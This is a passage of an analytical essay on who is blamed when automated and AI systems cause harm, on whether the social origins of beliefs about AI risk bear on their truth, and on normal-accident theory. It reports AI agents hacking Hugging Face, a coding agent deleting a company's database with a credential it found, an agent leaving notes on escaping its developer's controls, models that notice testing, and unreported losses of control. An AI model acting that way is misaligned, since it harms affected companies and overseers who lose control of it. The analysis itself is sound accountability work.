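Elish's main aviation case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot can't work without that measurement, so it shut off and the pilots had to fly the Airbus themselves, without the protections that normally prevent a stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air too steeply to hold the plane up. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but one of the junior pilots raised it.

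The plane's design made the mistake harder to correct. At very steep angles the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, so whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Neither of the two pilots at the controls could feel what the other was doing, and once, one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

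After Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, French investigators cited both the feedback from the plane's systems and the crew's training and responses. American news reports led with the pilots' confusion. CNN waited until the second half of its story to mention that Airbus already knew ice could block the tubes that measure airspeed and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane.

Elish thinks aviation rules encourage people to blame the pilot. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight a computer controls. Regulators also count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the pilot is officially the only part of the system that malfunctioned. Yet pilots who spend long hours watching a computer fly tend to lose the skills they need in an emergency.

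She sees the same pattern in a 2018 crash in Arizona, where a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian. The car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Volvo's own emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving. But within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Police later said the driver had been streaming a television show. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber.

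Elish doesn't deny that these people made mistakes, or that automation has made flying safer overall. A few accidents and their headlines can show that moral crumple zones exist, but not how common they are. An experiment that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2020 gives her some support. Participants read about imaginary crashes in which a person and a car's software shared control. When only one of them made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine, but when both did, they blamed the machine less than the person.

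### When the machine takes the blame

Elish also describes a contrasting case, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The technicians couldn't have seen the software error that caused the overdoses, and The New York Times put "Computer Mistake" in its headline. The manufacturer still faced many lawsuits, so blaming a machine doesn't necessarily excuse its maker.

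People tend to trace responsibility back through a chain of causes until they reach somebody's free choice. Nobody supposed that the Therac-25 had decided to hurt anyone, which may be why people looked for humans to blame. If you lend a friend your car and its brakes fail, people may ask how well you maintained it, but if he deliberately runs someone over, they will mostly blame him. Critics fear that the word "agent" makes an AI system seem more like the friend than the brakes, and so shifts blame away from the people responsible for the system.

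Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that describing AI agents as "rogue" has obscured OpenAI's accountability since its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general opened inquiries, and much of the public discussion of those inquiries adopted this language. Nguyen and colleagues warn that if investigators begin by asking why the model behaved as it did, the company can present the incident as new and unforeseeable. They want investigators to start with managers' decisions, such as OpenAI's choice to resume its tests two days after an alert revealed a serious compromise of its own systems.

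That is good advice about where to begin. But Nguyen and colleagues also write that a model's outputs are "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans". This goes too far, because those decisions don't determine everything a trained model does. Investigators who neglect the agents' behaviour will also find it hard to tell which safeguards would have stopped the agents.

### Advice to journalists

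In September 2026, the Associated Press (AP), whose style guide many newsrooms follow, warned journalists against describing AI in human terms. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* quotes the warning: "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want, or understand." The AP advised journalists to explain instead what a system does and how well, who built it, and whom it could affect. Landymore (2026) reported in *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* that AI enthusiasts reacted angrily. Darth Sahara (2026), writing for a Russian technology site, reported in *Можно ли говорить, что ИИ «думает» и «понимает»?* that some specialists found the advice too categorical.

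Telling readers who built an AI system is useful whatever one believes about machine minds. The claim that AI systems want nothing is more doubtful, because saying that a chess engine wants to win can be a good way to predict its moves.

Anika Collier Navaroli, who discusses the guidance in a Columbia Journalism Review column, believes that human-like language hides the flaws that people design into these systems. She describes a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi without asking, having learned on an earlier holiday that the password was a surname and a room number. She finds it as absurd to say that software has "escaped containment" as it would be to say so of the child. But her story also resembles what people who worry about misalignment describe, because the child wanted to play a game and got past a barrier in a way the adults hadn't expected. The adults would still have had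 to pay any bill the child ran up.

In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) suggest wording that attributes agency to the people who use a system rather than to the system itself. This wording could create moral crumple zones of its own, since the user is often the nearest human, as the pilots of Flight 447 were.

A single sentence can also describe an AI system as an agent and blame the company that made it. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an AP report published after the AP's warning, describes an AI system that hacked another company "on its own" while reporting a lawsuit against the company that made it. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a model that gained access to other people's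 networks, but the 15 states in the coalition hold OpenAI responsible for the lack of safeguards.

There is only weak evidence that describing AI as an agent leads people to blame companies less. In a 2020 experiment on AI-generated art, Ziv Epstein and colleagues found that describing the AI as an agent or as a tool changed how people divided credit among those involved, but people may not assign blame for harm the way they assign credit for art. Researchers could test this more directly by giving two groups the same accident report, with "the agent decided to delete the files" in one version and "the company's software deleted the files" in the other, and asking how much the company should pay. The agent wording might lead some readers to excuse the company and others to think it reckless to sell software that makes such decisions.

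### The man with the hammer

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, the main US consumer protection agency, has made a similar argument about the law. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he promised to keep resisting the "anthropomorphizing of these tools", according to Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (2026). He compared an AI agent to a hammer and said the man who wielded it should suffer the consequences. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, considers this the Trump administration's clearest statement so far on liability for autonomous agents, but Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, points out that no rule, statute or court decision supports it.

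Ferguson also claimed that audit trails show supposedly runaway agents doing what people had instructed them to do. Brinsa, a consultant, describes an incident that doesn't fit this claim. In April 2026, a coding agent was working under explicit safety rules for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. When the agent had trouble with a credential, it found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database and backups in about nine seconds.

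No one had told the agent to make the deletion. But someone had left a powerful token where the agent could find it, and the cloud provider's system carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. Investigators can still hold people responsible for those choices.

The hammer comparison also favours toolmakers, much as "people kill people" favours gun makers. In 2024, Ferguson dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, partly because he didn't think a developer should be liable merely because customers could use its product to deceive. OpenAI can't rely on that argument over Hugging Face because it was running the agents itself. PocketOS would be worse off under the comparison because, as the tool's user, it might have to bear the whole loss even if the companies that supplied the agent and the cloud service had also been careless.

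Criminal law has a more serious gap. In Senate subcommittee testimony reported by Zweifel-Keegan, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm agrees that agents don't act independently of their creators. But the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, covers only people who "intentionally access" a computer. If nobody at a company meant its agent to break in, prosecutors may have no one to convict, even if they call the agent a tool. Congress could close the gap by making it an offence to run an agent recklessly.

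### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so it doesn't have to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to hack Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. At a press conference, Attorney General Rob Bonta rejected the idea "that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

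Yet California's case depends on the models doing things nobody planned. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI knew its models "do not behave predictably" and can act destructively or deceptively to complete a task. He also quotes a warning from current and former OpenAI employees about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

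If these allegations are true, they make OpenAI more blameworthy. The company didn't need to know which computers its agents would attack, or how, to foresee that they might attack someone's.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit singled the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. That would be a poor excuse, because a company can hardly claim to be surprised by a problem its whole industry knows about. Pusateri also said that OpenAI had worked to understand "misaligned model activity", the kind of phrase that Nguyen and colleagues distrust.

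California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits it made from them. It also wants two defendants to each pay a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $400,000, so the order could matter much more.

### An elephant at the circus

Courts have long held people liable for things that act in ways nobody planned. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus*, an English case from 1957, a small dog frightened a circus elephant, which went after it and knocked over a booth, injuring a woman inside. The elephant was well trained and nobody had told her to charge, but the circus had to pay because the common law made anyone who kept an animal of a dangerous species liable for the harm it did, however careful they had been. The judge didn't have to call the elephant a tool to reach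 this result, and the elephant's fright didn't excuse the circus as a friend's deliberate choice might excuse the person who lent him a car.

The traditional rule for dogs and other tame animals was less strict. An owner who had not been careless was liable only if he knew that his particular animal was dangerous. Under such a rule, evidence about the animal's disposition helps the victim. Evidence about how a model behaved in earlier tests could likewise help a court decide what its developer knew, so investigators have good reason to study the model as well as the managers' decisions. An AI developer also has less excuse than the owner of an elephant, because it trained the system's dispositions and can test them before release.

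Many people who warn about misalignment want companies to face more liability. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers to warn that people could lose control of AI, supported a 2024 California bill, SB 1047. It would have let the attorney general sue developers who neglected safety duties and whose models then caused catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it.

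The law professor Gabriel Weil goes further and proposes strict liability for harm done by advanced AI systems. He recognises that the threat of damages is a weak deterrent against the worst disasters, since a company can't pay more than it owns and there may be no court left to enforce a judgment. He therefore wants courts to add punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Under that rule, a break-in that did little lasting damage could still cost a developer a great deal, and the developer might have to pay more if the evidence showed more clearly that its agents had been out of control.

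## Whether the social causes of beliefs about AI risk bear on their truth

People who disagree about AI risk often try to explain why their opponents believe what they do. Critics say that companies warn of extinction because it makes their products sound powerful, or that worried engineers grew up on science fiction. People who are worried reply that the critics are in denial. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which sorts the arguments of speakers in this debate, gives examples from both sides. Two speakers attributed public fear to fiction and culture, and one attributed talk of extinction to male status anxiety. Six blamed complacency and denial for delaying work on safety.

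Any of these explanations could be right whether AI is dangerous or safe. Sociologists of science have had rules for this kind of explanation since the 1970s, and they are stricter than most people in the AI debate seem to realise.

### Bloor's four rules

David Bloor's symmetry principle is one of four rules he set out in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976) for what he called the strong programme in the sociology of knowledge. Earlier writers who looked for social causes of scientific beliefs mostly studied mistakes, because the evidence seemed enough to explain why scientists got something right.

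Bloor's first rule, causality, is that sociologists should look for whatever causes a belief, and he accepted that social causes work alongside other kinds. The second, impartiality, is that they should explain true beliefs as well as false ones. The third, symmetry, is that the same kinds of cause should appear in both explanations. Someone who said that one scientist was persuaded by evidence and his rival by vanity would be explaining both beliefs, but not symmetrically. The last rule, reflexivity, requires sociologists to explain their own beliefs in the same way.

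A French dispute of the 1860s illustrates this. Félix Pouchet, a naturalist in Rouen, believed that microbes could arise from lifeless matter, while Louis Pasteur believed that they came from germs in the air. Pasteur opened 20 flasks of boiled yeast extract high in the Alps, where the air is clean, and microbes grew in only one. Pouchet and two colleagues ran a similar experiment in the Pyrenees with boiled hay, and microbes grew in all eight of their flasks. The French Academy of Sciences appointed two commissions to judge the dispute. Both favoured Pasteur from the start, and Pouchet withdrew each time.

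In 1974 the historians John Farley and Gerald Geison argued that politics had helped Pasteur in the debate over spontaneous generation. Many people in Napoleon III's France associated spontaneous generation with atheism and a threat to public order, and Pasteur was a religious and political conservative. When microbes grew in some of his early experiments, he assumed he had made an error and didn't publish the results.

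Pasteur was right, but Pouchet's flasks really did behave as he reported, because hay carries spores that survive boiling, which nobody discovered until the 1870s. If Pouchet had opened his flasks in front of the commission, he might have won. A symmetrical history therefore uses religion, loyalty and experiments to explain both sides, and it would look much the same if Pasteur had been wrong.

Bloor's symmetry principle is a rule for explaining beliefs, and he did not intend it to settle whether they are true. Farley and Geison did not show that germs don't exist, and a sociologist who traces fear of AI to funding and friendships has not shown that AI is safe. Philosophers have attacked the strong programme on other grounds, for example by arguing that computers can make discoveries without any social life.

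### Explaining the people who worry

The best-known study of people who worry about AI risk is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024). They describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and examine four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, takes a job at an AI company and still spends evenings on the same forums, meeting the same ideas at every stage. Money also supported the community, including grants from a fund attached to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until the exchange went bankrupt in 2022.

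A funder's own figures are consistent with this. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* reports a 2023 survey that asked people to name the four biggest influences on their careers. Without prompting, 60% named a programme or organisation that the funder supported, most often a university group. But the question was about careers rather than beliefs, and some of these people may have joined a group because they were already worried about AI risk.

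Ahmed and colleagues mostly keep to explaining why people hold these beliefs. They do write that understanding this culture is "crucial to evaluating" its claims, which could refer to its forecasts or to its arguments. Anyone relying on a forecast from a web forum should find out how the forecasters arrived at it, but learning who first posted the argument about shutdown cannot reveal a flaw in it. The study also leaves out rival communities, such as the AI ethics researchers who criticise AI safety. That is a reasonable limit for one paper, but someone who reads only this study may conclude that only one side's beliefs have social causes.

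*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) makes better use of the study by treating the community's social weaknesses as a reason to test its claims rather than dismiss them. It points to the community's reliance on trust and reputation and the danger that everyone will come to think alike, and proposes a code under which researchers publish their materials so that outsiders can check and challenge them.

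In a 2024 paper, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres ask how artificial general intelligence (AGI) became such a dominant goal. "TESCREAL" is their acronym for seven overlapping movements, from transhumanism to longtermism, and they trace the values behind the goal to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. If their history is right, it is a good reason to ask whose lives the builders of AGI have in mind when they promise to benefit humanity, but it doesn't show whether anyone could control such a system.

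Gebru and Torres have a separate argument that does bear on control. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises it as the claim that nobody can build a safe system whose applications are undefined. An engineer can test a bridge because she knows what will drive over it. This argument doesn't depend on the history of eugenics, and people who fear misalignment could accept it.

Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, asks whether the acronym is informative. One difficulty is that it covers both people racing to build superintelligence and people who want governments to forbid it, so whatever they have in common can't explain why they disagree.

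Vassilis Galanos, a sociologist of technology, applies the method that Pinch and Bijker used to study bicycles. Galanos's *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk* describes groups competing to define "AI" and "existential risk". Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, who had little or no experience of programming AI, popularised doomsday scenarios between 2014 and 2018. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos 2019) calls such commentators' knowledge of AI "questionable". This is a fair reason to give Hawking's word less weight on AI than on black holes, but it doesn't apply to Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make today's systems possible.

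Galanos also offers a social explanation for some of the doubt about AI risk, which is less common. Researchers in symbolic AI, who write explicit rules for machines to follow, remembered the "AI winters", when funding dried up after earlier promises failed. They were wary of grand claims and often criticised talk of existential risk. Past disappointment helps to explain their doubts, much as prestige helps to explain why others believe in the risk. Oldenburg and Papyshev are similarly even-handed and ask the same questions of all three of their camps.

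### From explaining to debunking

Some recent critics move from explaining why people make claims about AI to judging whether those claims are true. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that companies keep investors interested by making promises too distant for anyone to check, and that warnings of extinction help because fear holds attention as well as hope does. This may explain much about how AI companies raise money. But his introduction says that experts dispute whether AGI is feasible, while his discussion calls it a fiction precisely because "it is not technically feasible", and nothing he reports about investors settles that dispute.

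O'Sullivan makes a similar argument. He traces talk of superintelligence from Cold War strategists at the RAND Corporation, through a small group of internet philosophers, to well-funded institutes and government advisers. He concludes that the fundamental question is who benefits from the belief that AGI is coming, not whether it is coming. But a belief can be true even if someone benefits from it, as insurance companies do from people's well-founded fear of fire.

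Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, criticizes both the origins of speculation about AI and the arguments for it. He traces the speculation to science fiction, religious longing and charlatanism, and suggests that engineers' taste for science fiction may be a sign of emotional immaturity. He also objects directly to Bostrom, saying there is no reason to think that software built to pursue a fixed goal would invent the idea of domination and make that its ultimate purpose. This objection is more useful than the remarks about engineers because it has an answer, which is that in the argument from misaligned goals, the software would seek power only as a means to its goal.

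The computer scientist Cal Newport more successfully separates the social causes of beliefs about AI risk from the question of whether they are true. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he guesses that a "technological salvation ideology" drives companies to build ever more independent agents, but his case about the danger doesn't depend on that guess. He worries about a narrow class of agents that have hacking tools and few safeguards and run for days without supervision, and he thinks companies could stop building them without losing much. He also doubts that agents based on language models can become superintelligent on their own.

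### Explaining the people who don't

Bloor's rules apply to the sceptics too. A scholar who has spent twenty years finding the people behind supposedly autonomous machines would have to withdraw many of her claims if some machines did things that nobody had chosen. Her colleagues and journals reward her for tracing a machine's actions to people, not for attributing them to the machine. Research on present harms also competes with AI safety for grants and politicians' attention. Investors have a simpler motive for scepticism, because they would lose money if governments restricted AI.

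Loyalty to a discipline may also influence sceptics. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities. Academics therefore often meet their claims on unfamiliar websites, under names they don't recognise. All of these explanations for scepticism are plausible guesses rather than findings.

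Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the claim about power-seeking in the argument from misaligned goals. Some of the others may know the idea by another name, or may have decided that the literature wasn't worth reading. But an expert who has never encountered an argument hasn't evaluated it, so their disbelief isn't evidence against it.

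The technology journalist Casey Newton offers a less flattering explanation in his Platformer column *A big week for AI denialism*. In July 2026 he posted on the social network Bluesky about a report that an OpenAI agent had left notes on how to escape the company's controls, and many of the replies were hostile. Some called the story marketing, others said agents have no intentions, and one said the model had merely learned from science fiction and hackers' stories on Reddit. Newton says all of these replies are invitations to stop thinking about AI, and that he can see their appeal because the implications are so unpleasant.

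Newton answers his critics' replies before explaining why they make them. He argues, for example, that the Hugging Face attack would have been an odd marketing stunt, since OpenAI's models hacked one of the company's own partners and OpenAI took days to notice. But "denialism" is a loaded word for disagreement. Newton also compares people who say "follow the money" to climate change deniers, and then attributes a motive to his critics. If motives were enough to discredit an argument, his own would be suspect too, because his fiancé works at Anthropic, as he discloses at the top of the column.

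### When a cause counts against a belief

The genetic fallacy is concluding that a belief is false because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake with its tail in its mouth. Dreams are an unreliable source of chemical ideas, but other chemists could test this one, and benzene does have a ring structure.

The origin of a belief can still matter. If you learn that a friend got her weather forecast by tossing a coin, you no longer have a good reason to rely on it, even though it may be right. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. Its premises are that a certain cause produced the belief and that this cause would have produced it whether or not it was true. Its conclusion is that the believer has no good reason for the belief, not that the belief is false.

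Richard Joyce, a philosopher who uses such arguments against belief in moral facts, imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. If you found out you had taken one, you could no longer trust your memory on the subject and would have to look it up, even though Napoleon did lose.

Most sociological accounts of AI risk show only that forums, funders and friends spread belief in it. Universities spread belief in evolution through salaries, exams and prizes, but that is no reason to doubt evolution. To debunk the fear of AI, a critic would also have to show that the same people would be just as afraid if AI systems were easy to control.

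Pointing to the social causes of a belief can debunk it only if people take the belief on trust. When researchers publish an experiment that others can repeat, it doesn't matter what first made them suspicious of the AI model, because others can check the result. A person's background matters more when nobody can check what they say, as with a forecaster's hunch that the chance of disaster is 20%, or an employee's account of what colleagues say in private.

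### How much a warning is worth

Most causes of belief are more informative than a coin toss, so it helps to measure how informative they are. A warning is evidence of danger only if people are more likely to give it when the danger is real than when it isn't. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the warning if the danger is real divided by its probability if the danger isn't. Even an alarming warning is weak evidence if this ratio is close to 1.

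Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a certain kind of AI is extremely dangerous, and then the head of an AI company warns that it is. You think there is a 90% chance he would give this warning if the danger were real, and a 60% chance he would give it if it weren't, because warnings attract attention and investors. Out of 1,000 such situations, the danger would be real in 100, and he would give the warning in 90 of those. He would also give it in 540 of the other 900. The danger is therefore real in 90 of the 630 cases with a warning, or about 14%, so his warning should raise your estimate only slightly.

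Now suppose the warning comes from an employee who has to give up a lot of money to make it. People rarely do this, so you put the probability of such a warning at 0.3 if the danger is real and 0.05 if it isn't. You would expect 30 warnings from the 100 dangerous cases and 45 from the other 900. The danger is real in 30 of those 75 cases, or 40%. The likelihood ratio for the employee's warning is 6, compared with 1.5 for his boss's.

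On these numbers, you would learn more from the boss's silence than from his speaking up. He stays silent in only 10 of the dangerous cases but in 360 of the others, so his silence would cut your estimate from 10% to about 3%.

People who say that AI companies warn of doom as marketing are in effect saying that a company's boss would be almost as likely to give the warning if AI were safe as if it were dangerous. By the same test, an investor who would call AI safe whether or not it was gives us no information by doing so. A sociologist who concluded, against the habits of her field, that a model had pursued a goal nobody gave it would be a better witness than one who found human decisions behind everything. The same goes for an AI safety researcher who lost friends by saying that the danger was exaggerated.

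### Jacob Coxon's equity

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that his former employers were "gambling with our lives". He was 27 and had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, when a model learns from huge amounts of data. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying, "This is not a marketing stunt".

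Coxon had some evidence for this. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. Other researchers had resigned over safety, but they had worked for years and presumably kept their stock. Coxon still owns equity in OpenAI, so he could profit if talk of extinction raises the value of every AI company, though publicly campaigning to restrain those companies seems a strange way to do that.

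The colleagues who supported Coxon in public kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Saying this about his employer was probably uncomfortable, but he gave up less than Coxon did by resigning.

Coxon's sacrifices are good evidence that he meant what he said, but they don't show that he was right, because a community can produce conviction as well as pass on information. Thousands of Americans who followed the preacher William Miller sincerely expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, and some farmers left their crops in the ground.

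If life in an AI company could make someone this certain even when there was no real danger, the second probability in the example has to go up. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.25 gives 225 false warnings for every 30 true ones, and the estimate falls from 40% to about 12%. Research like that of Ahmed and colleagues can therefore inform our estimate of the danger, by helping us judge how easily a community would come to believe in the danger even if it weren't real.

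The evidence about Coxon is mixed. He worked on making models more capable, so worrying about them was not part of his job. In TIME's interview *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he says he left because progress was speeding up and was not under control. The interview cites the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's use of about 10,000 agents over 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A fear that grows in response to events like these is more trustworthy than one that would have grown without them.

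On the other hand, Coxon had spent three years among people with similar fears and discussed his decision with many of them. Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, attributes the way Coxon talks to an "intentionalist culture", in which people explain what a model does by what it was trying to do. Salvaggio also points out that Coxon sees some truth in science fiction writers' habit of having smarter machines take over. That habit is a weak reason to expect a takeover, because writers need interesting plots and obedient machines don't provide them.

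The number of people who could have resigned also matters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI companies employ 5,000 researchers, and that each has a one in 1,000 chance of quitting with a public warning in a given year even if there is no danger. The chance that at least one does so that year is over 99%. We would then learn almost nothing about the danger from the fact that somebody quit, and would have to look at how many did and why.

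There have been several costly warnings. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, lists the departures of Hinton from Google in 2023, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever from OpenAI in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic in February 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies also signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of pacing AI development. How much these warnings add to the evidence depends on whether the people reached their views independently. In the example, a second costly warning would raise the estimate from 40% to 80% if it came from somebody who had reached the same view independently, but would leave it at 40% if that person was only copying the first. Warnings from people who read the same forums and eat lunch together probably add something in between.

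The size of a post's audience doesn't help show whether its claims are true. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, while Leike's very similar one had 6.1 million. Lichtenberg suggests that anger about data centres had prepared people to listen, and that an "availability cascade" may account for the rest of the post's reach. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use this term for a belief that seems more and more plausible because people keep hearing it. As Lichtenberg notes, a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one.

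Readers who already know about the Navier–Stokes result and the Hugging Face attack shouldn't treat Coxon's alarm about them as further evidence. But he can add what he saw inside the companies. He told Axios that models' awareness of being tested was "just a daily fact" of working with them. Outside researchers with access to the models can check this. He also says that executives who sound measured in the press privately admit to being afraid. If so, their public statements understate their fear, but we would still need to know what made them afraid.

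## How organisations and tightly coupled systems produce disasters

Sociologists have studied failures of power stations, space shuttles and airliners since the late 1970s. Many of these disasters involved neither a malicious person nor a machine with aims of its own. Critics of treating AI as an autonomous agent can therefore draw on existing theories of catastrophe, and don't have to believe that technology is safe.

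### Four small failures at Three Mile Island

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Pumps that helped cool the reactor stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed, so no water got through. A relief valve opened to let off pressure and then stuck open, which drained cooling water from the reactor. A newly installed light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut.

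Other instruments suggested that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, as their training required. More than half of the core melted. Perrow writes in *Accidents, Normal* (2001) that the staff could easily have handled any one of the four failures if it had happened alone.

Charles Perrow calls an accident "normal" when the system's properties make it something to expect, even if it rarely happens. Systems prone to such accidents have two properties. Interactive complexity means the parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't easily follow. Tight coupling means steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, so trouble spreads before anybody has worked out what is wrong. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so its failures are easy to understand even when nobody can stop them. A university is complex but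 loosely coupled, since a colleague can take over an absent teacher's class. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

An invented example shows why engineers can miss the danger. Suppose a plant has 1,000 parts, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of being out of order on a given day. The chance that four particular parts are out of order together is one in a trillion, which seems safe to ignore. But there are about 41 billion ways to choose four parts from 1,000. If one in a thousand of these combinations could defeat the safeguards, the plant would have an accident about every 66 years, and a country with 66 such plants would have about one a year.

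Adding safeguards doesn't necessarily help, because each is another part that can fail. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of metal installed for extra safety broke off and blocked the coolant. Perrow wanted societies to make the most dangerous systems simpler and more loosely coupled, and to scale back or abandon any they couldn't change in this way.

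By Charles Perrow's own count, most accidents are not the "normal accidents" that he attributed to complex, tightly coupled systems. He excluded Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger because people had made large, avoidable mistakes.

### How NASA got used to damaged seals

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters would fail in the cold. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

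The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained the decision in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights, but because the shuttles had come back safely, NASA gradually came to treat the damage as acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, stress that it doesn't require bad intentions, since the managers who approved the launch believed it was safe. Repeated delays had also reversed the burden of proof, so anyone who wanted another delay had to show that flying was dangerous.

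The 24 safe shuttle missions before Challenger's last flight were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Even if every flight had carried a one in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been about 38%.

The STS scholar John Downer reads Vaughan's evidence differently. In *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (2019), he argues that complex machines never behave exactly as predicted, so engineers see many small deviations and can't tell beforehand which ones matter. This is persuasive about the early flights but less so about the last one, because Thiokol's engineers had picked out the right part the night before.

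### Why tests cannot show extreme reliability

Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that even the most rigorous assessment of a complex technology can contain errors that nobody can detect. He set out much of the reasoning in an earlier article, *The Aviation Paradox* (2017). Regulators commonly require that a critical aircraft part run for a billion hours, on average, before it fails. Downer points out that to demonstrate this, a test would have to run for more than 114,000 years without a failure.

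Engineers get round the problem by using backups. If two parts each have a one in 10,000 chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in 100 million. But parts often fail for a shared reason. If just 1% of failures disabled both parts at once, the chance would be about one in a million, a hundred times higher. Measuring that 1% would take another impossibly long test.

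A test also has to resemble real use in every way that matters, and testers can't list all those ways in advance. In 1988 a large section of a Boeing 737's fuselage tore away over Hawaii. Salt air, a particular pattern of rivets and small manufacturing flaws had together weakened the aluminium, and neither the designers nor the regulators had tested that combination.

Yet modern airliners are about as reliable as the regulators' calculations predict. Downer argues that this is because airlines have made tens of millions of flights in aircraft of very similar design, and because the industry investigates crashes minutely and changes its designs slowly. Learning from real failures made airliners more reliable than testing could have. Reactors are too few and too varied for their operators to learn in this way.

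AI developers have some of the airlines' advantages. A popular language model answers more requests in a day than there are airline flights in a year, and every copy is identical. But companies replace their models every few months, and they can learn little from millions of harmless conversations with one model about what its successor would do with access to a power grid.

### Aircraft carriers and a bear on a fence

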